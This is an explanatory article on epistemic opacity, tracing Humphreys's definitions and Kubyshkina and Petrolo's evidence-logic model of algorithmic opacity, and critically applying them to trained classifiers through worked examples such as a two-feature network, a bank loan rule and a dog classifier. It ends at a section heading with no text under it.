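# Epistemic opacity and trained classifiers: how far formal definitions of transparency apply to machine learning

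## What are epistemic opacity and a trained classifier?

Epistemic opacity is a lack of knowledge about how a process arrives at its result. A process is opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to deciding whether to accept its result, and transparent to a person who does. The philosopher Paul Humphreys applied the term to computer simulations in 2004, and other philosophers have since applied it to algorithms in general and to machine learning.

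A trained classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories using what it learned from examples. In a program that separates good loans from bad ones, for instance, a learning procedure extracts the rule, or something that functions as one, from past cases, so nobody has to write it down. Many people call such programs opaque, which seems natural. Humphreys, however, framed his definitions of opacity for programs that scientists had built from equations they already had, and it takes some work to see what those definitions imply for a program derived from data.

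### Why simulations raised the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works through a mathematical model step by step to find out approximately how the model behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began to use simulations just after the Second World War. One reason to run a simulation is that nobody can solve the model's equations exactly. *Opacity thought through* (2021), by the philosopher Claus Beisbart, uses a climate model of the British Met Office as an example. In a run of such a model, the average sea level might rise by 0.44 metres over some period. That number ought to follow from the equations and the starting conditions, but no climatologist can confirm this by redoing the arithmetic, because there is far too much of it.

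Humphreys named this situation epistemic opacity in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He wrote that the link between a simulation's starting state and its end state is opaque in many cases because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Humphreys attributes opacity to two sources. A computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed does not make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too quickly for anyone to watch, yet a programmer can read the code and logs afterwards and understand it at once. Long programs are hard to understand this way because checking every line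 could take more than a human lifetime.

The wording that most later authors quote comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, an article they usually cite by its print date, 2009. Take a process P, an agent X and a time t. The article's two definitions then come to this:

- P is *epistemically opaque* to X at t if and only if P has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
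- P is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every epistemically relevant element of P.

Humphreys was answering two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that theories of knowledge had nearly always been theories of human knowledge, and that simulation makes humans less central. Before the 1940s, theoretical scientists could not automate the path from a theory to its application in a way that hid the details from everybody. A group of mathematicians could divide up the checking of a proof too large for any one of them to grasp, but Humphreys argued that no group can in practice reproduce or understand the computation in most simulations. Simulations of many interacting individuals may also produce large-scale patterns that nobody could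 have derived without running the program. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he called the anthropocentric predicament.

Creel treats Humphreys's 2004 and 2009 definitions as equivalent because he continued to describe transparency as stepping through a process from input to output. But the definitions differ in strictness. In 2004 a simulation was opaque because most of its steps could not be inspected, while under the 2009 definition one unknown relevant element is enough. The later definition therefore makes many things opaque to many people. Bookbinding, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is opaque to anyone who has never learned how it is done.

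Essential opacity covers only the serious cases. A reader who has never learned bookbinding can take a course, but no course will enable a human being to go through all the operations of a climate simulation. Each addition in the run may be easy to check, but the run is still essentially opaque if nobody can check every operation.

Interpretations differ on how strictly to take the word "impossible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, essential opacity differs from ordinary opacity in kind, not just in degree, because it stems from what the agent is and so holds for every agent of the same nature. Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads the impossibility as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power, and infers that better tools of analysis can shrink the range of what people cannot know. Humphreys's text favours the practical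 reading. He wrote "in practice", and he dismissed as a "philosophical fantasy" the appeal to a future computer that would calculate everything instantly. He also allowed that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a model's equations, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Strictly speaking, they would have replaced the opaque process with another one that leads from the same model to its results, without making the original computation any shorter.

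### An agent, a time and a set of elements

The 2009 definition makes opacity relative to an agent, so the same program can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. Zednik illustrates this with a system that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller who operates it has to know what type of data goes into the fields for income and date of birth, and which output to pass on to the back office. An engineer who wants to improve the system has to know the variables between the input and the output. The philosopher Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that agents vary on two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want from a system, while whole populations share limits on how much information they can take in. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human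 being, or to a scientist, of average ability.

The time matters because people learn and forget. An engineer may be unable to explain a program's output on Monday but able to do so on Friday, after reading the logs. That is too late for someone who has to act on the output on Tuesday. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, builds such a deadline into the concept by defining opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person responsible for the decision. Humphreys's own t is only an index and sets no deadline. His definition of essential opacity does not mention a time, as one would expect if the obstacle lies in the agent's nature.

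Humphreys's definition is weak because it leaves open which elements of a process are epistemically relevant. He remarked in a footnote that this depends on the kind of process. He also gave an example from mathematics, where one reader of a proof needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds the same step too trivial to mention. Beisbart argues that this gap leads to a dilemma. Suppose we divide a climate simulation coarsely, so that each element is the model's solution for one date. These elements are plainly relevant, but a scientist can know their outcomes because they appear in the output. If we instead divide the run into single additions, there are too many elements for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque. Letting the agent's interests decide what is relevant does not help, since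 a process would then become transparent to anybody who did not care how it worked.

Most of these problems disappear if we count an element as relevant when the agent must know it to be justified in accepting the result. Humphreys's remark that no human can "examine and justify every element" of a simulation points towards this reading. One faulty addition can spoil a sea-level forecast, so a person who has to vouch for the forecast by checking the calculation needs to know every addition. An agent's indifference also no longer makes a process transparent, because what it takes to justify a result does not depend on the agent's curiosity. The reading leaves open the large question of how much a person must know to be justified. People trust what they see through a microscope while knowing little optics, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether they need to know more.

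### Written algorithms and learned ones

In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, the logicians Ekaterina Kubyshkina and Mattia Petrolo (2022) start from a standard textbook description of an algorithm as a well-defined computational procedure that takes some values as input and produces others as output. They define an algorithm as opaque to an agent who lacks justification for at least one of its input, procedure and output.

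The three parts are easy to identify in an algorithm that a person has written. For example, a bank might refuse every applicant who asks to borrow more than three times their yearly income. The input is two numbers, the loan and the income. The procedure is one multiplication and one comparison, and the output is "accept" or "refuse". Any employee can check a decision, and the bank can say why it chose the rule.

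In supervised learning, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases, so the bank does not have to write it. The developers begin with a *training set*, a collection of past cases, each with its correct answer, or *label*. In Zednik's loan system, the cases are earlier applicants and the label records whether they repaid on time. The developers describe each case by its *features*, the properties that the classifier uses, such as income, age and home address. They also choose the general form of the model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Choosing a neural network leaves open the values of its *parameters*, the many numbers that determine how strongly one quantity influences another. A *learning algorithm* sets these values. It typically starts from random values, computes the model's answers for some training cases, compares them with the labels, shifts each parameter slightly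 in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model assigns a label to any new case that has the right features. Its mapping from features to labels is the *learned function*. To test the function on new cases, the developers run the model on a *test set*, labelled cases that they kept out of the training, and count the errors.

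*A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) uses "parameters" for what most machine-learning researchers call features, and "hyperparameters" for values that give the significance of each feature. Most researchers would call those values "weights", which are parameters in the ordinary sense, and use "hyperparameter" only for settings that the developers fix before training, such as the size of the network.

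Developers thus decide a good deal about a classifier, but Zednik points out that they do not typically choose its parameter values, and to that extent they do not determine how the system solves its problem. They can usually look the values up. Creel concludes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces, each with its own input, procedure and output. This distinction is easy to miss when people talk about "the algorithm".

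| | Learning algorithm | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The labelled training set | The features of one new case |
| Procedure | Steps that people wrote, for adjusting parameters | A computation that depends on the parameter values |
| Output | A set of parameter values | A label |

The learning algorithm's output supplies part of the trained model's procedure. Only the learning algorithm takes the training set as input, so the model can still run after the training set is deleted. A person can also know one algorithm without knowing the other. The learning algorithm may fit on a textbook page that a student can follow, while the engineers who ran it on ten million cases cannot understand the model it produced. Creel's account separates three forms of transparency, and the form that concerns which algorithm a program carries out applies to both the learning algorithm and the trained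 model.

### One function in two forms

A very small classifier helps show the difference between knowing a computation and understanding it. It labels objects that have two features. The colour, x1, is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the shape, x2, is 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. Red cylinders and blue boxes get the label 1, while red boxes and blue cylinders get the label 0.

As a decision tree with two levels, the classifier looks like this:

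```
if the object is red:
    if it is a cylinder: label 1
    otherwise:           label 0
otherwise:
    if it is a cylinder: label 0
    otherwise:           label 1
```

A small neural network can compute the same labels, but the simplest kind cannot. The original perceptron, which Creel describes, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Suppose a perceptron gave the right labels, with output 1 exactly when b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 0, for fixed numbers b, w1 and w2. The blue box requires b > 0 and the red cylinder requires b + w1 + w2 > 0. Adding the two gives 2b + w1 + w2 > 0. But the red box requires b + w1 ≤ 0 and the blue cylinder requires b + w2 ≤ 0, which together give 2b + w1 + w2 ≤ 0. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights works.

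The network needs intermediate quantities, which engineers call hidden units. Two are enough:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 1 − h1 + 2·h2

The expression max(0, z) stands for z if z is positive and for 0 otherwise. It is one of the most common building blocks of modern networks. There are only four possible objects, so a complete check is short:

| Object | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Label in the tree |
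|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 |

The tree and the network compute the same function on these four inputs, but only the tree reads as a rule. (They differ on other inputs. For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, the formula gives 0.5, while the tree has no branch for an object that is half red.) An engineer who opened the file with the network's parameters would find nine numbers: 1, 1, 0 for h1, then 1, 1, −1 for h2, and −1, 2, 1 for the output. None of them means "red cylinder". With some patience, the engineer might notice that h1 counts how many of the properties *red* and *cylindrical* an object has, and that h2 is 1 only when it has both. The formula then starts from 1, subtracts 1 for each property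 and adds 2 if both are present, which amounts to the rule "both or neither". These weights are whole numbers picked by hand. Training would more likely produce long decimals, and a network of practical use has thousands or billions of weights.

The example also shows that the training data may not determine which function is learned. If the training set contains blue boxes, blue cylinders and red boxes but no red cylinders, both the function above and one that gives the label 1 only to blue boxes fit it perfectly. Which one the training produces depends on the form of the model, the learning algorithm and perhaps the random starting values. A test set containing a red cylinder would distinguish them.

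Someone who has the nine numbers and the three formulas can work out by hand that a red box gets the label 0. They can inspect every step, so nothing here is opaque by the 2004 standard. They may still be unable to say what red boxes and blue cylinders have in common. Humphreys's 2009 definition does not settle whether the network is opaque to them, because it does not specify whether the epistemically relevant elements include the rule "both or neither" or only the arithmetic.

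## How is opacity defined formally for any algorithm?

Humphreys's definition doesn't settle whether the nine-number network is opaque, because it doesn't specify which elements of a computation are relevant. Kubyshkina and Petrolo specify three. They define an algorithm as epistemically opaque to an agent A at a time t if and only if, at t, A lacks an epistemic justification for its input I, its procedure P or its output O. They call this analysis the IPO model. An algorithm is transparent only to someone who has all three justifications. Kubyshkina and Petrolo conclude that the vast majority of the algorithms people deal with every day are opaque to them.

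### Justification in place of knowledge

Humphreys defined opacity by what an agent does not know, without explaining what knowing is. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it is not knowledge.

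Kubyshkina and Petrolo conclude that a definition of opacity must be careful about justification, and they make it the central notion. They draw on *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), which treats a computation as an argument from premises to a conclusion. The epistemically relevant elements are then the steps of the argument, and knowing them means having access to them and being able to check them. Someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world" can justify every step, so the program's execution is not opaque to them. Durán and Formanek also considered defining knowledge as justified true belief plus some further condition, but avoided this as too contentious.

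Replacing knowledge with justification makes it unnecessary to define knowledge, but it does not exclude lucky cases like Smith's, because Smith has a justification. An analyst might study the manual for the wrong program, which happens to use the same procedure as the one on her computer. She would have a justified true belief about the procedure but arguably would not know what it is. The program on her computer would be opaque to her under Humphreys's definition but not under the IPO definition, unless "justification" excludes such cases in a way Kubyshkina and Petrolo do not specify. They could reply that opacity concerns whether people have good grounds for accepting what a computation does, and that the analyst had good grounds.

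In some settings, knowledge may matter as well as justification. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque AI systems can undermine doctors' knowledge even when the systems are reliable. A doctor who cannot tell how a system reached its answer may hold a justified, true belief that could easily have been false. A definition of opacity that mentions only justification does not capture this loss of knowledge.

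### Three kinds of opacity in face recognition

Kubyshkina and Petrolo take their three elements from the textbook description of an algorithm, so the list is the same for every agent. For Zednik, an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output, and for many agents a network's parameters are unsuitable for such explanations. The fixed list also covers more than some other accounts do. In the version of Schliesser's definition on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), the input and output are known, so only the procedure can be opaque.

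Kubyshkina and Petrolo illustrate their definition with a convolutional neural network that recognises faces. Such a network slides small grids of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, then passes the results through further layers. It can be opaque to a user in three ways:

- **Input.** The user may not know which images the developers used to train the network. The problem is not the photograph that the user inserts, but how it relates to the training images.
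- **Procedure.** The user may lack access to what happens in the hidden layers, for instance because they do not know what a convolution is.
- **Output.** The result may conflict with what the user believes. The user knows that two photographs show the same face, but the network classifies them as different.

Any of these can in principle occur without the others, though the authors add that in most real algorithms they are entangled.

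The example counts the training images as the network's input, although only the learning algorithm takes them as input. A user may have good reason to ask about these images, since a network trained on young faces may do badly on old ones. But the input clause then describes the learning algorithm's input, while the other clauses describe the network's procedure and output.

Under the procedure clause, the nine-number network's procedure is not opaque to someone who has the three formulas. Kubyshkina and Petrolo explain that having evidence for a procedure means understanding a particular way of producing an output from a given input. Someone with the formulas understands such a way, even if they never notice that the formulas amount to "both or neither". This explanation is less helpful for a network with a billion weights, because it does not settle how much detail the understanding must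 include.

### Possible worlds and pieces of evidence

To reason about their definition more exactly, Kubyshkina and Petrolo translate it into epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. This logic uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, an agent is usually said to know a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. For example, someone on a railway platform may consider possible both a world w, in which the train is late, and a world v, in which it is on time. They know that there is a train, since there is one in both worlds, but they do not know whether it is late.

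A bare set of worlds records what an agent has ruled out but not the evidence that did it. The particular logic that Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt comes from van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, in *Evidence Logic*, and it represents each piece of evidence by a set of worlds, those in which the evidence would be correct. If the station display announces a delay, the traveller has the evidence set {w}. If a phone app shows the train on time, the traveller has {v}. van Benthem and Pacuit (2011), in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, where these models first appeared, use two worlds to distinguish four situations. In the traveller's case they are:

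| The traveller's evidence sets | Has evidence that the train is | Believes that the train is |
|---|---|---|
| {w, v} | – | – |
| {w, v}, {w} | late | late |
| {w, v}, {v} | on time | on time |
| {w, v}, {w}, {v} | late, and also on time | – |

The set {w, v} appears in every row because the set of all worlds always counts as evidence in this logic, though it carries no information. An evidence set cannot be empty, so no single piece of evidence contradicts itself. Two pieces can contradict each other, as in the last row, and a piece can be misleading, meaning that its set does not contain the actual world.

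An *evidence model* consists of a non-empty set of worlds W, a relation E that gives each world w a collection E(w) of evidence sets, and a valuation V that fixes in which worlds each basic statement is true. Defining belief also requires the notion of a scenario. A *scenario* at w is a collection of compatible sets from E(w) to which no further set from E(w) can be added without making the collection incompatible. When there are finitely many worlds, the sets in a collection are compatible if at least one world belongs to all of them. The general definition requires this of every finite selection from the collection. Each scenario corresponds to a way of trusting as much of the evidence as possible. The last row of the table has two scenarios, one made up of {w, v} and {w}, and the other of {w, v} and {v}.

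The three operators, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo write them, are true at w under these conditions:

- **Kφ** is true if φ is true in every world in W.
- **□φ** is true if E(w) contains at least one set such that φ is true in all its worlds.
- **Bφ** is true if, for every scenario at w, φ is true in all the worlds that the sets of the scenario share.

□ requires only one piece of evidence, whereas B takes all the evidence into account. The traveller with conflicting reports therefore has evidence both for and against a delay, but believes neither that there will be one nor that there won't, because the two scenarios conflict. Van Benthem and colleagues write A instead of K and introduce it for technical convenience, though they note in a footnote that "the agent knows" is a natural reading.

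### The formula for opacity

Kubyshkina and Petrolo change this logic by splitting its basic statements into separate stocks for inputs (a, b, c), procedures (α, β, γ) and outputs (p, q, r). K applies only to inputs, □ only to procedures and B only to outputs. An input may be a picture, which is neither true nor false, so they read "a is true at w" as "a belongs to w", and they treat procedures in the same way. Outputs are ordinary propositions. For an algorithm x with input a, procedure α and output p, the definition of opacity becomes

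O = ¬Ka ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬Bp

where ¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or". The algorithm is opaque to an agent who does not know the input, has no evidence for the procedure or does not believe the output. It is transparent if Ka, □α and Bp are all true.

Because each operator applies to its own kind of statement, a failure in one clause implies nothing about the others, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo intend. In the original logic, as van Benthem and Pacuit observe, the agent has evidence for and believes whatever is true in every world, so K would imply the other two operators if all three applied to the same statement.

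The operator □ also suits procedures with many steps. An agent may have evidence for α and evidence for β but none for the two together, because no single evidence set supports both. Van Benthem and Pacuit note that combining them takes the agent some work. An engineer who has read separate documents about two parts of a program but has never put them together is in this position. The logic can thus distinguish being able to check each step from having checked the whole, a difference central to Humphreys's concern about simulations.

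The formula has no counterpart to the time t in the definition. Each model represents one moment, so a new model is needed when an agent learns something. Van Benthem and Pacuit's 2011 paper is mostly about such changes, including adding and removing evidence, and its methods could supply a counterpart to t.

### A transparent algorithm and an opaque one

Kubyshkina and Petrolo give four small examples, each with the worlds w, v1, v2 and v3, where w is the actual world. In their transparent example, the only evidence set is W itself, and a, α and p are present in all four worlds. The three clauses are quick to check:

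1. The input a belongs to every world, so Ka is true.
2. There is one evidence set, W, and α belongs to all its worlds, so □α is true.
3. The only scenario consists of W alone. Its worlds are all four, and p is true in each, so Bp is true.

None of the three parts of the formula for opacity holds, so the algorithm is transparent.

The agent in this example has no evidence beyond the uninformative set W, like the traveller in the row of the table with no evidence about the train either way. This may seem odd, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo do not comment on it, but they could reasonably reply that the choice of worlds reflects the agent's background knowledge. An agent who rules out every world in which the algorithm uses another procedure has already settled which procedure it uses, though the model does not record how.

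In the example of an algorithm with an opaque output, the agent has a second evidence set, {w, v1, v2}. The distribution of a, α and p is as follows:

| World | Input a | Procedure α | Output p | In the second evidence set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| v1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| v2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| v3 | yes | no | yes | no |

1. The input a still belongs to every world, so Ka is true.
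2. The set W does not support α, because α is missing from v3. But α belongs to all the worlds in {w, v1, v2}, and one such set is enough, so □α is true.
3. The two evidence sets are compatible and form a single scenario. The worlds they share are w, v1 and v2. Since p is false at v2, Bp is false.

The third part of the formula, ¬Bp, holds, so the algorithm is opaque. The output is correct because p is true at w, but the agent cannot exclude v2, where the output is wrong. In one of the two remaining examples, the agent does not know the input because a is missing from v2. In the other, the agent has no evidence for the procedure because α belongs only to v1 and neither evidence set is contained in {v1}.

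### Nothing connects the three parts

These models treat a, α and p as separate labels, so nothing in the logic guarantees that applying the procedure α to the input a yields the output p. For example, the bank's rule refuses anyone who asks for more than three times their yearly income, so it accepts an applicant who earns 50,000 and asks for 100,000. An employee might know the application and understand the rule, but believe that the answer is "refuse" because a colleague said so and she did not do the calculation. If p stands for the refusal, then Ka, □α and Bp are all true, and the algorithm counts as transparent to her even though she is wrong about its output.

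Kubyshkina and Petrolo give the three statements a common superscript to show that they concern the same algorithm, but this does not exclude "refuse" as a value of p for this applicant. They treat an algorithm as a system that contains all its inputs, procedures and outputs, and the bank's algorithm outputs "refuse" for other applicants. Their explanation of □ provides a better answer, because someone who really understands a way of producing outputs from inputs can work out that this application leads to "accept". This is a fair account of what they had in mind, but it relies on the explanation in words for what the logic was supposed to do. In 2023, Petrolo and colleagues conceded that the earlier framework left the relation between the three parts implicit, and added a symbol for it.

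### Agents who are mistaken

Logicians call an operator *factive* if it applies only to truths, as the word "know" does in ordinary speech. Kubyshkina and Petrolo write that their K is not factive, because an agent may know the data that an algorithm uses even if the data are incorrect. Their formal rule appears to conflict with this, because K requires a to belong to every world, including the actual one. Van Benthem and colleagues also give axioms that make their version of the operator factive.

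The conflict disappears once we separate the income stated on the form from the applicant's actual income. If an applicant who earns 30,000 writes 50,000 on the form, an employee can know that the form gives 50,000. Because K is factive, the form must in fact give 50,000, but the applicant need not earn that amount. The employee may therefore satisfy the input clause and still have no good reason to accept the bank's decision, which rests on a false income.

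One way to defend this is Beisbart's argument that opacity concerns only *conditional* justification, that is, whether a result follows from the model's assumptions and starting conditions. Simulations of imaginary worlds, such as one with a modified law of gravity, can be opaque even though there is nothing real for them to get right. On this view, whether the applicant told the truth is an important question but not one about opacity.

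The other two operators are not factive in any sense, so an algorithm can be transparent to an agent who is wrong about both how it works and whether its output is right. Kubyshkina and Petrolo do not discuss this stranger result. Let a belong to all four worlds, let α and p hold only at v1 and v2, and let the evidence sets be W and {v1, v2}. The agent knows the input. She has evidence for the procedure because {v1, v2} supports α. The single scenario leaves v1 and v2, where p is true, so she believes the output. The algorithm is therefore transparent to her, although neither α nor p holds at w, the actual world. She might, for example, be relying on the manual for an older version.

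Kubyshkina and Petrolo could accept this result, since they chose justification over knowledge and justified beliefs can be false. They could also block it by requiring every evidence set to contain the actual world, w. All the sets would then be compatible and form a single scenario, and w would be among the worlds they share, so whatever the agent believed would be true at w. But then nobody could believe a false output. Bp would fail for everyone whenever p was false, so every algorithm that gave a wrong answer would be opaque to everyone, including the person who wrote it.

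### Disagreement is not opacity

Even without that requirement, the output clause causes problems when the program's answer is wrong. Suppose a programmer at the bank types 2 where the rule has 3. An applicant who earns 50,000 asks for 125,000, and the program refuses. An employee reads the code, notices the error and concludes that the refusal is wrong. She knows the input and understands the procedure, including its fault, but the program is opaque to her because she does not believe the output. A less attentive colleague reads the same code, takes the 2 for the bank's policy and accepts the refusal, so the program is transparent to him.

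If p is true only at v3, the opaque model above represents the attentive employee. She still knows a and has evidence for α, and the output is false in every world that her evidence leaves open (w, v1 and v2). She correctly believes that the output is false, but the formula still gives O.

This verdict seems wrong. Opacity was supposed to be a lack of knowledge or justification, and she lacks neither. She rejects the program's answer because she understands the program. The verdict also suggests the wrong remedy, because someone who finds a program opaque needs more information about it, while the bank needs to correct a number. Disagreement with the output also adds no opacity in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's own illustration, where a user knows that two photographs show one face. That user may have no idea how the network works, but in that case the procedure clause already makes it opaque.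 The disagreement may still be a good reason to investigate.

Durán (2025) makes the best case for the output clause in *Beyond transparency*, where he argues that all opacity can be understood as a lack of proper justification for an algorithm's output. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang could identify the functions in the network that account for this score and still have no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. The output clause covers such cases, in which a person understands a procedure well but has no reason to accept its results.

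Durán's example shows that understanding a procedure is not enough to justify its output, but it does not show that the missing justification is a kind of opacity. A critic who rejects the idea of reading criminality from faces can explain what is wrong with the network's results, and inspecting the network further would not give the critic a reason to accept them. The output clause does not distinguish this critic from someone who has no idea what to think of the results.

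A small repair would separate the two. If we replace ¬Bp with ¬(Bp ∨ B¬p), the output is opaque only to an agent whose evidence establishes neither that it is right nor that it is wrong. The program would then be transparent to the attentive employee. The original opaque model would still be opaque, because its agent could not exclude v2 and did not believe that the output was false. Kubyshkina and Petrolo's verbal explanation of Bp would have nearly the opposite effect. They say it means that the output is consistent with the agent's evidence, which is weaker than their formal rule. In their opaque model, p is consistent with the evidence because it is true at w and v1, so the algorithm would be transparent on this reading. An output would be opaque only to agents who believe it is false, including the attentive employee.

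Beisbart's idea of conditional justification goes further than either change. He distinguishes what a simulation implies about its model from what scientists conclude about the real world. Applied to the bank, p would mean that this program, given this application, returns "refuse", rather than that the applicant should be refused. The attentive employee believes that for the right reason. A user of the face-recognition network could also have a justified belief about what it returns, because its answer is on the screen. To demand more than reading a screen, the clause would have to require that the agent be justified in believing that the procedure leads from the input to the output. The 2022 logic cannot express that belief, because B applies only to outputs and no formula relates an output to the input and procedure that produced it.

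## How was the definition adapted to classifiers, and does it work?

In 2023 Petrolo and colleagues tried to fix two faults in the 2022 logic. Its account of what it takes to justify an input or an output was too idealised, and it did not connect input, procedure and output. They kept the verbal definition unchanged and built a richer logic that can refer to individual photographs, their features and their labels. They admit that the new logic is more intricate and less intuitive than the old one, but consider this necessary for applying the definition to real machine-learning systems.

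The new logic can express the missing link, but its conditions for justification, as written, are so weak that a classifier can count as transparent to someone who has two incorrect manuals for it that contradict each other.

### The new input, procedure and output

The logic covers classifiers trained by supervised learning. The input is the test set, whose members are called data points. The procedure consists of the training set and the model. The model consists of the features (called "parameters" in the paper, hence the letter P below), values that give the significance of each feature, a target, and a mathematical function that corresponds to the learning algorithm. The target is the property the classifier is supposed to detect, such as being a photo of a dog. The output is the test set with the model's labels attached.

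The definition therefore treated the training data as part of the input in 2022 and as part of the procedure in 2023, so not knowing which photos the developers used for training no longer makes the input opaque but concerns the procedure. This fits a trained model better, but the procedure now combines the training set with the model trained on it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) separates training from the trained model in deep neural networks (those with many layers), because people can follow how the training works but cannot survey everything that governs the trained network's behaviour.

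The formal definitions do not separate the two. They mention only data points, features, the target and a relation R, which stands for the process that turns inputs into outputs. They have no symbol for the training set, the weights or the learning algorithm.

### The definitions

The new models add a domain D to evidence models, in which an agent's pieces of evidence are sets of possible worlds. D contains the data points that might occur in a test set. At each world, the model specifies which data points have which features, so a photo can have a dog-like head in one world and not in another. ∀x means "for every data point x". The operators K, □ and B keep their truth conditions, but each can now apply to any kind of statement.

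A classifier with the features P1, …, Pm describes a data point a by the statement

±P1(a) ∧ … ∧ ±Pm(a)

where ∧ means "and", and ±Pj(a) stands for Pj(a) if a has the feature and for ¬Pj(a) if it does not. It will be convenient to call this statement the profile of a and to abbreviate it as F(a). With T for the target, the four definitions are:

- *Justification for the input (Definition 3.4).* For every data point a in the input, ¬K¬F(a). The agent has not ruled out the profile that a has.
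- *Justification for the procedure (Definition 3.5).* ∀x□R(x, F(x), T(x)). For every data point, the agent has some evidence that the process R evaluates it, given its profile, with respect to the target.
- *Justification for the output (Definition 3.6).* For every data point a in the input, ¬B¬R(a, F(a), T(a)). The agent does not disbelieve the result of the process for a.
- *Opacity (Definition 3.7).* The classifier is opaque to the agent if and only if, for every data point a in the input, K¬F(a) ∨ ¬∀x□R(x, F(x), T(x)) ∨ B¬R(a, F(a), T(a)).

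The printed Definition 3.7 lacks the R in its last part, evidently by mistake. The classifier is transparent to an agent who has all three justifications.

The input and output clauses are much weaker than in 2022, when the agent had to know the input and believe the output. Now it is enough that she does not know or believe the opposite. For the output, the formula now matches Kubyshkina and Petrolo's earlier explanation in words.

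### A cat photo and a dog classifier

The paper's example is a classifier that distinguishes photos of dogs from other images by three features: the form of the head (P1), the form of the nose (P2) and the length of the whiskers (P3). The input a is a photo of a cat. The form of this cat's head happens to be suitable for a dog, based on the training set, but its nose and whiskers are not. The profile F(a) is therefore P1(a) ∧ ¬P2(a) ∧ ¬P3(a).

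In the model of a transparent classifier there are two worlds, w and w′, and a second photo, b. At w the agent has two evidence sets, {w, w′} and {w′}. The authors describe only w′ in detail, where the photos have these features:

| Photo | Dog-like head | Dog-like nose | Dog-like whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (the cat) | yes | no | no |
| b | yes | yes | yes |

R holds of both photos at w′, each with its own profile. The three justifications follow:

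1. F(a) is true at w′, so the agent has not ruled it out.
2. The evidence set {w′} supports the statement about R for a and also for b, so she has evidence for every data point.
3. Her two evidence sets are compatible and form one scenario, whose sets share only w′. R holds of a there, so she does not disbelieve the result.

In each of three further models, the agent lacks one justification. In the model for the input, the cat photo lacks P1 in both worlds, so the agent has ruled out its real profile. She may not be aware that the classifier looks at heads, or she may be convinced that no cat's head could match a dog's. In the model for the procedure, she has no evidence about b, which might be a photo of a wolf. In the model for the output, R does not hold of a in either world, so she disbelieves the result. In the imagined case, the classifier has taken the cat for a dog and she knows that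 this is wrong.

The definitions require the features to be "mutually exclusive and exhaustive", but this was probably meant to apply to the profiles. Three features give eight possible profiles, and every photo has exactly one of them. On this reading, photo b fits the definitions, and they are no weaker. Taken literally, the requirement means that every photo has exactly one of the three features, but photo b has all three. It would also make the classifier useless, because no dog could have both the right head and the right nose.

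Petrolo and colleagues do not discuss this problem or the ones that follow, but readers can check them all against the paper's definitions. It is a seven-page workshop paper, which they intended to follow with a proof system and a comparison with other accounts of opacity. No journal version appears in dblp's *Ekaterina Kubyshkina*, a bibliography last updated in January 2025, or among the publications on the University of Milan's *Kubyshkina Ekaterina* page. Petrolo returned to the subject in a talk with Naibo, "Algorithms and ML systems: An epistemic comparison", listed in the programme of a July 2025 research meeting at the University of Milan (2025).

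### The missing label

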